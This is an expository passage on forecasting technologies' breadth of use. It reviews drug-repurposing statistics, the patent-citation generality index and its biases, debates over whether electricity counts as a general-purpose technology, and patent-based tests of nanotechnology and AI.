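The share of drugs that gain a later use depends heavily on what counts as a use. In *Repurposing existing drugs for new uses*, Sahragardjoonegani, Beall and colleagues (2021) counted only uses that the FDA approved after a drug's launch. They followed 197 drugs that reached the market from 1997 onwards and later faced generic copies, and 64 gained such a use. In *Subsequent Indications in Oncology Drugs*, Patterson, Motyka and colleagues (2024) counted any approved change to a cancer drug's stated purpose, including its use at an earlier stage of the same cancer.

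| Drugs | What counts as a later use | Share with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| US best-sellers of 1993 | Important later uses | About 90% |
| 40 leading British products | Later or unlicensed uses in prescriptions | 53% |
| 83 drugs approved 1998–2000 | Any use in the database not rated ineffective | 84% |
| 197 drugs that later faced generics | Uses the FDA approved after launch | 32% |
| 86 cancer drugs approved 2008–2018 | Any approved change of purpose | 65% |

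(Andriani and colleagues also give a figure of about 9 percent for drugs with no later use, which would raise their 84 percent to 91.)

The regulator's log is the cleanest of these records, but it is incomplete. Dartmouth Medical School's *Doctors Widely Prescribe Drugs For Uses Not Approved by the FDA* (2006) reports that 21 percent of prescriptions in a sample from 2001 were for conditions the drug was not approved to treat. Some of those uses work, but others have little evidence behind them.

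Money also affects which uses enter the log. A company has to pay for trials to get a new use approved, and has little reason to do so once generic copies are on sale. Sahragardjoonegani and colleagues estimate that the 197 drugs would have gained 134 new approved uses instead of 116 if generic competition had remained several years away. Some drugs look narrow because nobody paid to test them further, much like the useful technology in the seven-sector example that stalled for lack of investment.

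### Do early second uses predict later ones?

The widening reading implies that a drug that has gained one new use is more likely to gain another. The counts in Sahragardjoonegani and colleagues' study allow a rough check. Of the 64 drugs that gained a new use, 29 (45 percent) gained at least one more. If the 116 new uses had been distributed at random among the 197 drugs, about 88 drugs would have gained at least one, and only about 27 percent of those would have gained another. New uses therefore do cluster in certain drugs, but this check can't distinguish naturally versatile drugs from drugs whose makers tried harder.

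The evidence from the cancer drugs studied by Patterson and colleagues is less encouraging. Of the 86 drugs, 56 gained at least one later use, 38 at least two, 25 at least three and 17 at least four. About two thirds of the drugs at each step went on to the next, so a drug with three later uses was hardly more likely to gain another than a new drug was to gain its first. However, the drug with three later uses had less time left to gain another, which may hide a real difference.

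The speed at which a drug gains later uses looks more informative. Patterson and colleagues sorted the 56 drugs with later uses into four groups by the typical gap between approvals. Drugs in the fastest group gained their first later use after a median of 0.7 years and ended with a median of seven later uses. In the slowest group, the medians were 5.7 years and one later use. Part of this relationship is circular, because the groups are based on gaps over each drug's whole history, and a drug with seven later uses in ten years must have had short gaps. To test whether early speed predicts later uses, a study would sort drugs by the first gap alone and then count the uses added after it.

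Other facts known by launch may better predict a technology's scope. Takahashi and Maeda (2026), in *Identifying Factors Associated with the Acquisition of Multiple Indications for Anticancer Drugs*, compared 48 drugs for solid tumours. Only 1 of the 9 first approved for a rare cancer had gained another use by the end of 2024, against 27 of the other 39. They ran no statistical tests, but a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 450 samples if the cancer's rarity made no difference.

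Drugs that worked well early also tended to gain more uses. Of the 7 drugs for which tumours responded in more than 20 percent of patients in the first human trial, 6 went on to several uses. Takahashi and Maeda had early response figures for only 29 of the 48 drugs, and companies may be more willing to publish good results. If the pattern is real, how well a drug works in its first use is a useful clue to how many uses it will eventually have.

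#### A good score that disappeared

Himmelstein, Lizee and colleagues (2017) show how easily a measure can look better than it is when tested in hindsight. In *Systematic integration of biomedical knowledge prioritizes drugs for repurposing*, they built a system to predict which drugs treat which diseases. As a baseline, they predicted treatments from only two counts, the number of diseases each drug was known to treat and the number of drugs known to treat each disease.

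The study scored predictions by the chance that a real treatment ranks above a drug-disease pair that is not a known treatment, so guessing scores 50 percent. The baseline, which used counts of known uses, scored 97.9 percent on the 755 treatments in the study's data, but the counts came from those same treatments. It scored 54.1 percent on treatments from another database that were missing from the study's data, and 62.5 percent on pairs that researchers had tested in clinical trials. Counting known uses was therefore only slightly better than guessing for finding other uses.

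Polanco and Newman (2025), in *Drug-disease networks and drug repurposing*, got a better result from a larger set of 2,620 drugs and 1,669 diseases. They hid a random tenth of the known treatments and tried to recover them from the rest. Using counts alone scored 72 percent. Methods based on the diseases a drug already treated, and on other diseases that shared treatments with them, scored about 86 percent, and the best model reached 95 percent. So the kinds of uses a drug has predict its next use better than the number of uses does.

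Hiding a random tenth of the treatments doesn't test whether early uses predict later ones, because doctors found many of the remaining treatments after the hidden ones. A fair test would use only the treatments known in, say, 2005 to predict those found between then and 2025.

Polanco and Newman also estimate that at most 288,000 treatments remain undiscovered among the 4.36 million drug-disease pairs with no known link. Chao's formula, by contrast, gives a minimum number of unseen uses. Their upper limit is 32 times the number of treatments in their data, so it rules out very little.

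### How far the drug record carries over

Most new uses of cancer drugs stay within cancer. Patterson and colleagues could attribute a later use to 56 drugs, of which 34 gained a use against another type of cancer and only 3 gained a use outside cancer. Kalyani and colleagues found a similar pattern in job advertisements, where technologies kept spreading to new places but their mix of industries barely changed. Drugs for other diseases seem to spread further. In Andriani and colleagues' sample, which divided diseases into 17 broad classes, about two in five later uses were in a different class.

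Drugs also differ from most technologies in that the molecule stays the same after launch, so new uses come from learning more about it or about disease. Computers and electric motors kept improving for decades, and such improvement can make a technology good enough for more fields to use. The finding that most of a drug's uses appear within five years is therefore probably too pessimistic for a technology that is still improving.

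## How patent citations measure breadth

Regulators and databases record what each medicine treats, but most technologies have no such register of uses, so patents are a common substitute. They cover almost every branch of industry, carry dates, and cite the earlier inventions they build on. If inventors in many fields build on the same patent, its idea probably has many applications.

### What a citation records

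Every US patent lists the earlier patents it cites. If patent B cites patent A, whatever A describes already existed, and B gives no rights over it. Applicants have a legal duty to disclose the earlier work they know about, but a patent examiner makes the final decision about what to cite.

Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, use patent citations to follow an invention's influence. The US Patent Office sorts patents into about 400 main classes by type of technology. Citations from patents in the same class suggest that people are developing the same line of technology further, while citations from other classes suggest that they are applying it elsewhere.

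A citation is evidence of further invention, but most people who use a technology never invent anything with it. A bakery that installs an electric oven, for example, generates no patent citation. Goldfarb and colleagues make this objection to patent measures in general, because breadth of use depends on adoption as well as invention.

### The generality index

The generality index measures how evenly a patent's citations are spread over classes:

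G = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Here s₁ is the share of citations that come from patents in one class, s₂ the share from another, and so on. Suppose a patent has 10 citations, split 4, 3, 2 and 1 across four classes. The squared shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30, so G is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. If all 10 came from one class, G would be 0.

G is also the chance that two citations picked at random come from different classes, if the same citation can be picked twice. With 10 citations, both picks are the same citation one time in ten, and they then always share a class, which makes G too low. Hall's *Note on the Bias in the Herfindahl Based on Count Data* proposes multiplying G by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of citations. In effect, this excludes the draws that pick the same citation twice. In the example, it raises G from 0.70 to 0.78.

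The bias is severe when a patent has few citations, because two citations can't come from more than two classes, however many fields will eventually use the idea. Suppose a patent's citations are equally likely to come from any of ten classes, so its true score is 0.90. Without the correction, the index would average 0.45 with two citations, 0.72 with five and 0.88 with fifty.

### Why new patents look narrow

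Hall and Trajtenberg estimate that a patent receives just over half of its eventual citations within six years of its application. Among patents cited at least once by 2002, the median patent from 1990 had five citations and the median patent from 1999 had one, and G is always zero for a patent with one citation.

In their data, average generality falls steeply for patents starting around 1993–1995. The data ended in 2002, so later patents had had less time to collect citations; inventions did not suddenly become narrower. Forecasters always face this problem, because the technologies whose scope is still unknown are the new ones.

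Hall's correction removes the bias on average, but the scores of individual patents stay very noisy. A broad patent might draw its citations equally often from ten classes, and a narrow one from two. With three citations each, their corrected index can only be 0, 0.67 or 1. The broad patent scores 0.67 about 27 percent of the time and the narrow one 75 percent of the time, so that score is only modest evidence of which kind a patent is.

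Pooling the citations to hundreds of a technology's patents removes most of the noise, but it does not help if the mix of citing fields changes over time. The correction treats the citations so far as a random sample of all those the patent will ever receive, an assumption it shares with the estimators of unseen uses. If inventors in the home field cite a patent first and those in other fields follow decades later, the corrected score will still be too low in the early years. Steam and the telegraph each took a long time to reach a second major field, which suggests that this can happen.

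### Searching for general-purpose patents

Hall and Trajtenberg wanted, among other things, to help identify general-purpose technologies early in their development. They had data on nearly three million US patents granted between 1967 and 1999, with citations up to 2002, and concentrated on the 780 most cited. To qualify, a patent needed more than three times as many citations as the patent at the 99th percentile. These 780 made up about one in 3,700 of the patents but received one in 100 of the citations. They averaged 0.64 on the generality index, compared with 0.53 for a sample of ordinary cited patents.

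The index treats all classes as equally far apart, though some are closely related. For example, the US system divides organic chemistry into a long series of classes that Hall and Trajtenberg regard as essentially one. A patent with 10 citations spread evenly over five of those classes scores 0.80, but it would score 0 if organic chemistry were a single class. Hall and Trajtenberg therefore calculated the index under five classification schemes and listed the 20 most general of the 780 patents under each.

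| How they classified the citing patents | Number of groups | Chemical patents in the top 20 | Computing and communications patents in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patent class | about 400 | 6 | 1 |
| Broader technology groups | 36 | 6 | 1 |
| International patent class | about 1,200 | 9 | 2 |
| Industry that makes the product | 37 | 6 | 0 |
| Industry that uses the product | 37 | 10 | 0 |

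Chemistry scores high under every scheme, including the one that puts all organic compounds in a single group, so its lead does not come only from how the Patent Office divides the field. The high scores may be right, because chemicals go into a great many products. The schemes often score individual patents differently, though. The correlation between a patent's score by US class and its score by industry of use is only 0.14.

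Scoring by industry of use should be the best way to search for wide scope. But it relied on a table that matches patent classes to industries, based on the work of Canadian examiners between 1990 and 1993. Those examiners had seen few software patents and hardly any internet patents, so the table handles both badly.

#### Growth, later citations and delays

Hall and Trajtenberg also measured other traits that a general-purpose technology should have. Such a technology should set off a burst of invention, so they looked for classes in which patenting grew fast. Data processing dominated the lists of fastest-growing classes in all three periods they examined, from 1975 to 1999, but the lists also included some unlikely classes. Patents for foundation garments, such as corsets, grew by 12 percent a year in the 1990s, from a very small base. The fastest-growing class between 1983 and 1992 was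 superconductor technology, which has since been limited to a few specialised uses, such as the magnets in medical scanners.

A patent can also influence later inventions indirectly, so they also examined the patents that cite the citing patents. Patents that cited one of the 780 averaged about 13 citations, compared with four for patents citing an ordinary patent, but were only slightly more general.

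General-purpose technologies take a long time to spread, which suggests that citations to them should arrive late, but citation delay alone was a poor way to identify them. Of the 20 highly cited patents with the longest delays, seven were for packages, bags and other containers, which belong to slow-moving fields. The only computing patent among the 20 was one on computer architecture that Siemens applied for in 1976. It had almost no citations until it expired in 1994 and later received over 200, so a forecaster relying on citations would have dismissed it at any point while it was in force.

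#### The 20 patents at the top

Hall and Trajtenberg combined the measures by looking for patents that ranked in the top fifth of the 780 on all three: generality, the generality of the citing patents, and growth of the patent's class over the next five years. They did this separately for each classification scheme, and 20 patents passed under at least one.

Eighteen of the 20 patents were in information and communication technology. Seven of these covered object-oriented or windows-based software, four covered commerce and communication over the internet, three covered audio and video, two covered handheld computers, and one each covered telecommunications and chip manufacture. The other two patents covered absorbable surgical stitches and a process for dissolving polymers, useful in papermaking and sewage treatment. Hall and Trajtenberg called the exercise a "qualified success" because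 software that lets people deal with one another over networks fits their idea of the general-purpose technology of the 1980s and 1990s.

The count of 20 patents is not evidence in itself, because if the three traits were unrelated, about six of the 780 patents would pass all three tests by chance under each of the five schemes. It is more impressive that 18 were in the same area, but the growth requirement probably explains much of that. When Hall and Trajtenberg ranked patents by generality alone, at most two of the top 20 were in computing and communications, but nearly all were when they ranked them by the growth of the citing classes. The search succeeded largely because it looked for fast-growing fields, and computing was one of them.

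One of the 20, the Freeny patent, shows how little a patent's original purpose can reveal about its later use. Charles Freeny applied in 1983 for a patent on a system that copies information into objects at a point of sale. A later owner used it in claims against Microsoft and Apple over internet commerce, which Freeny probably did not have in mind.

The exercise also relied on hindsight. The 20 patents date from 1970 to 1992, and their citations run to 2002, by which time it was already obvious that computers were widely used. Citations to a 1983 Xerox patent for managing software versions arrived after 13 years on average, and most of the evidence that puts the patent on the list did not exist in 1990.

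Hall and Trajtenberg acknowledge that their measures "give contradictory messages when taken separately" and that they had no established way to combine them. They suggest giving less weight to citations between classes that often cite each other, which would deal with the chemistry problem. They also warn that semiconductor companies began accumulating patents in the mid-1980s to fend off lawsuits and bargain over licences. The practice spread, so citations to older computing patents may have multiplied partly for legal reasons.

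Jaffe and de Rassenfosse, who reviewed citation-based research, write that citation habits differ between patent offices, examiners, periods and technologies. They see a more basic problem in Hall and Trajtenberg's work, because nobody has an independent measure of how general-purpose a technology is to check the citations against.

### Electricity fails the test

Electricity is probably the closest thing to an independent check on citation measures of breadth, since almost nobody doubts that its use became nearly universal. In *Was electricity a general purpose technology?*, Moser and Nicholas (2004) took 1920s patents owned by publicly traded companies and counted how often later patents cited them between 1976 and 2002. They compared electrical patents with chemical, mechanical and other patents.

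Patenting grew faster in electrical technology than in the other groups during the 1920s, and the electrical inventions were novel in that they rarely drew on earlier patents. But they scored lower on generality, received fewer citations per patent, and stopped being cited sooner. Few of the most general inventions were electrical. Fuller's patent for an electric contact was one of them, and it stood out because of a chemical discovery that alloys of silver and copper resist damage from heat and sparks. Moser and Nicholas concluded that their results contradicted the view of electricity as a general-purpose technology.

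Bekar and colleagues reject that conclusion. Inventors of household appliances, radios and computers did not cite patents for electricity, although none of these products works without it. Manufacturers rebuilt their factories around electric motors, but much of what they changed was never patented. A technology that everyone takes for granted also tends to attract fewer citations than a newer, more limited one. Moser and Nicholas also lacked the data to include computers and communications, which are among electricity's largest applications.

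These objections are strong, and the choice of dates adds another. Computer-readable records of US citations begin only in the mid-1970s, so the study counts citations made half a century after the patents were granted. By the 1920s electricity had already spread through most of American manufacturing. A patent from that decade was more likely to refine an established technology than to open a new field, and only a few patents of any kind are still worth citing fifty years later.

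Bekar and colleagues argue that patent data can never show that a technology is not general-purpose. They borrow Karl Popper's example of angels, whose existence could be proved by finding one but not disproved by failing to find one. That standard is too strict for forecasting, where a low score only has to make wide scope less likely. They concede this when they write that a candidate becomes dubious if nobody can find evidence of the defining traits.

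### Replacing citations with words

*Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (Petralia, 2017) argues that citation measures make electricity look narrower in use than it was. For example, Ampex's 1960 patent for a magnetic tape recorder repeatedly mentions the recorder's many electrical parts, but it cites only computing, communications and mechanical patents. The citations mark out what Ampex could claim, and Ampex did not claim to have invented the circuit, so the citation record does not count the recorder as a use of electricity.

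Petralia instead built three measures from the patents granted at the time, and applied them to American patents up to 1930 and slightly beyond.

- Patenting grew fastest in electrical and electronic technology, which went from about 1 percent of all patents in 1850 to almost 10 percent in 1930.
- Petralia searched the full text of patents outside the electrical classes for electrical vocabulary. In 1850 it appeared in under 5 percent of these other classes, and by the end of the 1930s in over 80 percent.
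- A patent can belong to several classes if its claims cover several kinds of invention. Petralia counted how many classes outside their own category electrical inventions shared a patent with. They began with fewer partner classes than any other category and had the most by the early 1920s.

Electricity passes all three tests, but Petralia set out to find measures that would detect it, reasoning that if patent data could not show electricity to be general-purpose, either the data or the definition must be at fault. The measures therefore need to be tested on other technologies.

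The details also favour electricity somewhat. A class seems to count as using electricity once electrical vocabulary appears in it, so the share of such classes would rise as the number of patents grew even if inventors' habits stayed the same. The 2017 study gives no matching figure for chemical or mechanical vocabulary. The maximum count of partner classes also differs by category. There are about 54 electrical classes and 120 mechanical ones, so an electrical invention can combine with around 380 outside classes and a mechanical one with only around 310. That difference could explain part of electricity's lead in the 1920s, but not its rise from last place.

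Petralia (2020), in *Mapping General Purpose Technologies with Patent Data*, developed the three measures further and applied them to computing and communications as well as electricity. Sectors with more patents in general-purpose technologies also tended to grow faster. Goldfarb and colleagues report that in Petralia's work the citation measures barely changed over long periods, while the new measures followed the technology's spread.

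The new measures use a patent's text and classes instead of a decade of later citations, so a forecaster can apply them as soon as the office publishes the patent. Goldfarb and colleagues put the usual wait from application to grant at about three years. Even so, the measures did not reveal electricity's scope much in advance. Electrical patents took the lead in partner classes in the early 1920s, when electric motors already supplied over half the power in American factories. Growth in patenting showed up decades earlier, but growth alone would also have picked out superconductors.

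### Recombinant DNA and a comparison group

In the 1970s Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a method for splicing genes from one organism into another, and their patents on it became a foundation of the biotechnology industry. Feldman and Yoon (2012), in *An empirical test for general purpose technology*, tested whether these patents show the traits of a general-purpose technology by looking for signs that the method complemented other technologies, applied widely and broke with what came before.

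Most usefully, Feldman and Yoon compared the Cohen–Boyer patents with a control group of patents that had similar origins. Histories of famous technologies lack such a control group. The Cohen–Boyer patents stood out from the others, and they concluded that patent data may reveal the traits of a general-purpose technology.

The comparison shows that these patents were unusual among their peers, but not how often an unusual patent leads to a technology with wide scope, because Feldman and Yoon started from a single candidate that they already considered credible. They also needed decades of citations, so their result came long after the industry had formed. Bekar and colleagues also object to the unit of analysis. They consider gene splicing one component of biotechnology, and biotechnology as a whole the general-purpose technology.

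### Why the tests disagree

| Study | Patents | Evidence of breadth | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and Trajtenberg | The 780 most cited, 1967–1999 | Classes and industries of citing patents, plus growth | Other patents | Mostly computing and communications |
| Moser and Nicholas | Companies' patents from the 1920s | Citations from 1976 to 2002 | Chemical, mechanical and other patents | Electricity less general |
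| Feldman and Yoon | Cohen–Boyer gene splicing | Decades of citations | Patents with similar origins | Signs of a general-purpose technology |
| Petralia | US patents up to the 1930s | Growth, vocabulary and shared classes | Chemical, mechanical and other patents | Electricity the most general by the 1920s |

Moser and Nicholas disagree with Petralia about electricity's breadth mainly because they count patent citations, while Petralia searches patents for words. An inventor who puts a motor in a sewing machine has used electricity, and Petralia's search would find it. But that inventor has no legal reason to cite a motor patent unless the new claims come close to it. Citations therefore work best for technologies that other inventors modify and worst for those they buy ready-made. They suit gene splicing, which researchers adapted to each new purpose, better than electricity, which reached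 most users as a finished supply.

Patent citations may become a less reliable measure of a technology's breadth as it matures. Once a technology is reliable enough to use without understanding it, its uses multiply while inventors have less and less reason to cite its patents. A falling generality score could then mean either that the technology is failing to spread or that it is widely used but rarely cited.

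The finding that electricity fell short also depends on comparing it with chemical patents, which lead Hall and Trajtenberg's rankings by generality. Chemistry may itself be general-purpose, in which case electricity's lower score shows only that it came second on one measure. Or chemical patents may score highly because of how patent offices classify them, which would make them the wrong benchmark.

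### What a measure that misses electricity is worth

If a measure misses electricity, a low score on it can't rule out wide scope, but a high score may still help identify broad technologies. Suppose a citation measure gives high scores to only 2 of the 5 broad technologies in the earlier invented population of 5 broad and 95 narrow ones. How much a high score helps then depends on how many of the 95 narrow technologies also score high.

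| Narrow technologies with a high score, out of 95 | Chance of wide scope after a high score | Chance of wide scope after a low score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 3% |
| 30 | 6% | 4% |

A low score is weak evidence in both cases, because most technologies stay narrow and the measure misses most of the broad ones. None of the four studies counted how many narrow technologies also scored high, so how well a high score predicts breadth is unknown. The same uncertainty applies to Graham and Iacopetta's patent test of nanotechnology and to later patent tests of AI.

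Data for a better test exist. *GPT Indicators* (Petralia, 2020) provides yearly figures on the growth of every US patent class since 1920, its use by other classes and its combination with them. Someone could list the classes that scored as highly in 1930 or 1960 as electricity once did, and count how many stayed narrow. The Patent Office moves old patents into newly created classes, which would leave some hindsight in the data, so the test would need the class the examiner first recorded for each patent. It would also need a measure of eventual scope from outside the patent record, such as the share of industries that bought the technology.

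## Early predictions of breadth: nanotechnology and machine learning

In the mid-2000s, economists began applying citation measures to nanotechnology, whose eventual scope was still unknown. Nanotechnology means making and using structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, a scale at which familiar materials can behave in new ways. Governments were spending heavily on it, and its supporters expected it to change computing, medicine, energy and clothing. Enough time has passed to compare those early scores with what happened. Economists later ran similar tests on machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules.

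### Nanotechnology's first scores

Youtie, Iacopetta and Graham (2007), in *Assessing the nature of nanotechnology*, searched US patents for nanotechnology keywords and found 12,553 granted between 1983 and 2005. They measured breadth using only the patents from 1990 to 1993, which had had over a decade to be cited. They compared these with computer patents, chosen as a broad technology, and drug patents, chosen as a narrow one, and calculated the generality index in three ways. The table gives the range of yearly averages.

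| How they sorted the citing patents | Nanotechnology | Computers | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patent classes | 0.60–0.62 | 0.61 | 0.38–0.39 |
| International patent classes | 0.58–0.64 | 0.40–0.45 | 0.38–0.39 |
| Broad technology categories | 0.49–0.54 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.26–0.28 |

Youtie and colleagues write that nanotechnology scored higher than computers on every measurement. But computers were narrowly ahead in their figures for 1992 and 1993 under US classes, so it is fairer to say that nanotechnology scored about the same or higher.

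They also looked back at computer patents from 1975 to 1979, which scored between 0.63 and 0.68, compared with an average of 0.49 for all patents. This early breadth gave them some confidence that nanotechnology's early scores were meaningful. But most of the citations behind the computer patents' scores came long after 1979, so a forecaster in 1980 could not have calculated them.

Youtie and colleagues warn that chemical and mechanical patents may have outscored electrical ones in Moser and Nicholas's study because those industries drew more on science. If so, the index may label any science-based technology as general-purpose, and nanotechnology is heavily science-based. Comparing nanotechnology with other patents on new materials could test this, but neither Youtie and colleagues' study nor the two that followed it did so.

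Graham and Iacopetta's 2008 draft extended the data to cover 1975 to 2006 and defined nanotechnology patents in three ways: by the US Patent Office's experimental class, by keywords, and by a European experimental class. These definitions covered 4,216, 9,707 and 10,148 patents, respectively. Of the 19,856 patents that met at least one definition, only 576 (2.9 percent) met all three. Yet the scores hardly depended on the definition. For patents granted from 1991 to 1995, they were 0.56, 0.56 and 0.57.

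| Years of grant | All patents | Information technology | Software only | Nanotechnology, any definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–1990 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 1991–1995 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 1996–2000 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Nanotechnology scored above information technology and slightly below software in every period. Graham and Iacopetta took the first result as strong evidence that nanotechnology was pervasive. Information technology includes much hardware and communications equipment, so whether nanotechnology looked broader than computing depended on which part of computing they compared it with.

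### The combustion engine as a narrow comparison

A high score is weak evidence of breadth unless narrow technologies score low. Graham and Iacopetta chose the combustion engine as their narrow case because one industry, car making, had been its main user. They used it in a second test, which measured how far knowledge spread from one technology into others.

One study calculated, for each of 424 US patent classes, the share of new patents that cited at least one nanotechnology patent. It ranked the classes by this share, then did the same for engines and information technology. In the class at the 99th percentile, about 9 percent of patents cited nanotechnology by 2002–2005, up from under 2 percent in the early 1990s. The figure was about 25 percent for engines and 80 percent for information technology. The gap narrowed further down the ranking, and at the 90th percentile the shares for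 nanotechnology and information technology were level.

Graham and Iacopetta concluded that knowledge from nanotechnology was spreading more evenly than knowledge from engines or information technology, though more thinly. Lasers had the same profile in 1970, with a little use in many fields. They forecast that, if the trends held, nanotechnology would catch up with engines at the top of the ranking in a little over a decade, and with information technology in more than half a century. They thought nanotechnology was on an S-curve and had not yet reached the turning point.

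A rising line may not mean much, because the engine's influence on other fields rose too, though it had been expected to stay flat or fall since the engine was a mature technology. In the 1990s, patents in most classes began citing a larger share of work from outside their own class, so almost any technology would have appeared to be spreading.

The 2008 draft gives no generality score for the engine, but *Nanotechnology as General Purpose Technology* (Kreuchauff and Teichert, 2014) does. It uses the ten most cited patents of each year from 1980 to 2008 to compare nanotechnology with information and communication technology and with engines.

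| Where the patents came from and how they sorted citations | Nanotechnology | Information and communication technology | Combustion engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, fine patent classes | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Worldwide, 30 broad fields | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| European Union, fine patent classes | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| European Union, 30 broad fields | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

The engine scored no lower than the other two with fine classes and worldwide patents. Engine design involves ignition, fuel supply and exhaust, each with its own classes, so engineers in a single trade can produce citations from many classes. This undermines the scores that both Youtie and colleagues and Graham and Iacopetta got with fine classes, because a technology they considered narrow could have scored just as well. The broad categories in the first study are more trustworthy, and nanotechnology scored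 well on them.

Kreuchauff and Teichert also tried the remedy Hall and Trajtenberg had suggested, which is to allow for how closely fields are related. They used an existing matrix showing how much more often than chance patents in one field cite patents in another. From this they calculated each technology's *technological coherence*, the average relatedness of the fields its patents fall into. A specialised technology should have a high coherence, since its fields are close neighbours. Worldwide, the engine scored 0.95, information and communication technology 0.66 and nanotechnology 0.63. It is the clearest separation in any of these studies, although it rests on a single narrow technology. (For the generality scores, they calculated the engine's values only every fifth year and filled in the rest with straight lines, then treated all 29 years as separate observations. Their significance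 tests therefore overstate how certain the gap is.)

They were more cautious than the earlier studies, finding nanotechnology less clearly general-purpose than information technology but potentially able to become so. One reason was that nanotechnology interested researchers in many fields, while far fewer firms had inventions to protect. At the 25 institutions that published most, nanotechnology accounted for about 6.5 percent of papers, compared with about 3 percent for information and communication technology. In the patent portfolios of 25 leading European companies, nanotechnology's share rose from about 1997 but stayed well below that of either comparison technology.

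### What became of nanotechnology

The case that nanotechnology failed as a general-purpose technology starts with patent data. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) includes nanotechnology as a benchmark for AI. The number of new US nanotechnology patents grew by an average of 17 percent a year in the 1990s and 9 percent in the 2000s, then shrank by about 2 percent a year from 2010 to 2019, while US patents as a whole grew by 8 percent a year. Graham and Iacopetta had judged that nanotechnology was still before the turning point of its S-curve, but on this measure it reached that point almost immediately afterward.

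Investors did badly as well. Tim Harper, who founded a nanotechnology consultancy and co-founded NanoSight, a maker of instruments for measuring nanoparticles, describes the bust in *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?* His consultancy had counted 187 venture capital deals by 2003. NanoInk, which sold an elegant method of writing at the nanoscale, failed because too few customers urgently needed it. Several nanotechnology-themed stock-market funds also disappointed investors.

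Harper nevertheless argues that only the label and the investment bubble failed, while the technology moved into existing industries under other names. Quantum dots, tiny crystals that emit precise colours, went into television displays. Oxford Nanopore reads DNA with nanoscale sensors, and its customers think of it as a sequencing company. Harper also lists uses in coatings, catalysts, batteries, water treatment, drug delivery and chips, and says the steadiest businesses were often the ones that sold microscopes and measuring tools to everyone else.

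Harper has a career in the field and therefore a stake in this account. The evidence is a list of examples, with no figures for how many firms or industries rely on nanotechnology. Harper does give figures for the effort put into the field. The US government's programme has cost nearly $47 billion since 2001, including the request for 2026, and the international standards committee has published 118 standards. These figures show that the field is active, but not where people use nanotechnology.

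Chips are the largest item on the list and the most doubtful. Graham and Iacopetta counted the shrinking of chip features from 90 to 45 nanometres as progress in nanotechnology. But chip makers had been shrinking transistors for decades, and their products met the definition of nanotechnology once the features fell below 100 nanometres. Nanotechnology is very widely used if chips count as part of it rather than as computing. Without them, it consists of useful but mostly modest improvements to other products.

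The feedback model gives a way to choose between the two views, because it requires a shared core that many sectors pay to improve. Steel, which Graham and Iacopetta proposed as nanotechnology's closest historical parallel, had such a core. Its price fell from about £22 a ton in 1850 to about £7 after new processes arrived at the end of the 1850s, and every user of steel could benefit. By contrast, a better quantum dot does not improve a water filter. Nanotechnology's users mainly share instruments and standards.

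The early studies were therefore probably right that nanoscale methods would reach many fields, but wrong, or at least premature, to treat this as a sign of a general-purpose technology. Harper's consultancy had identified the reason by 2003, when it argued that "nanotechnology market" was nearly meaningless as a category because it covered everything from chip making to cosmetics. A category defined by size includes many separate technologies, which together look broad even if each is narrow.

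### Four ways to identify an AI patent

AI is just as difficult to define. Hötte and colleagues applied four existing definitions to US patents granted from 1990 to 2019 and tested each resulting set of patents for growth, generality and combination with other technologies.

| How the method identifies AI patents | Patents | Average growth a year, 2010–2019 | Generality index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, such as "neural network" and "robot" | 67,187 | 22% | 0.76 |
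| A citation to at least one AI research paper | 178,004 | 11% | 0.73 |
| Codes and keywords from the World Intellectual Property Organization | 158,652 | 18% | 0.72 |
| The US Patent Office's own machine-learning classifier | 595,047 | 12% | 0.68 |

In the published version of the study, *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025), all four methods agreed on only 10,062 of about 732,000 patents, or 1.4 percent. The overlap is small partly because the keyword method found only 54,145 patents, fewer than in the earlier version, which capped the overlap at 7.4 percent. Still, more than four in five of those patents fail at least one other definition.

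A forecaster's conclusions would have depended on how AI patents were defined. In 2019, AI made up about 3 percent of new US patents on the narrowest definition and almost 17 percent on the widest. The keyword and World Intellectual Property Organization methods showed growth speeding up during the 2010s, while the other two showed it slowing down.

The method used to identify AI patents also affects how broad AI looks. Hötte and colleagues noticed that four terms ("machine learning", "neural network", "robot" and "pattern recognition") account for most of the patents found by keyword. Robots probably explain why 31 percent of that set falls in the patent section for industrial operations and transport, compared with 4 percent of the set from the Patent Office's classifier. The World Intellectual Property Organization's set is 95 percent physics because its method requires it. The keyword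 set's top score for generality may therefore be due in good part to including "robot" as a search term.

None of the four sets became more general over time. Between the 1990s and the 2010s, average generality fell from 0.77 to 0.76 for the patents found by keyword and from 0.70 to 0.67 for those found by the classifier, with the other two sets in between. The 2019 cut-off gave the newest patents little time to collect citations. Even so, a forecaster who took widening use as a sign of eventual breadth would have found no such sign in this index in 2019, three years before ChatGPT brought AI to the general public.

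### Why computing scored below the average patent

Hötte and colleagues compared AI with other groups of patents, and the result is awkward for anyone who wants to use the index as a signal. The table shows the pooled generality index and a second measure, the average number of other patent sections that cite each patent. (A note in the 2022 paper attaches the names of nanotechnology and biochemistry to each other's codes. The table here follows the codes.)

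| Patents | Generality index | Other sections citing each patent |
|---|---|---|
| Climate technology | 0.85 | 1.99 |
| All patents | 0.82 | 1.27 |
| Nanotechnology | 0.79 | 2.36 |
| Biochemistry and genetic engineering | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| AI, four definitions | 0.68–0.76 | 1.68–2.15 |
| Computing | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Wireless communications | 0.62 | 0.68 |

Computing is the one technology in the table whose wide scope almost nobody disputes, and it shares last place on the index.

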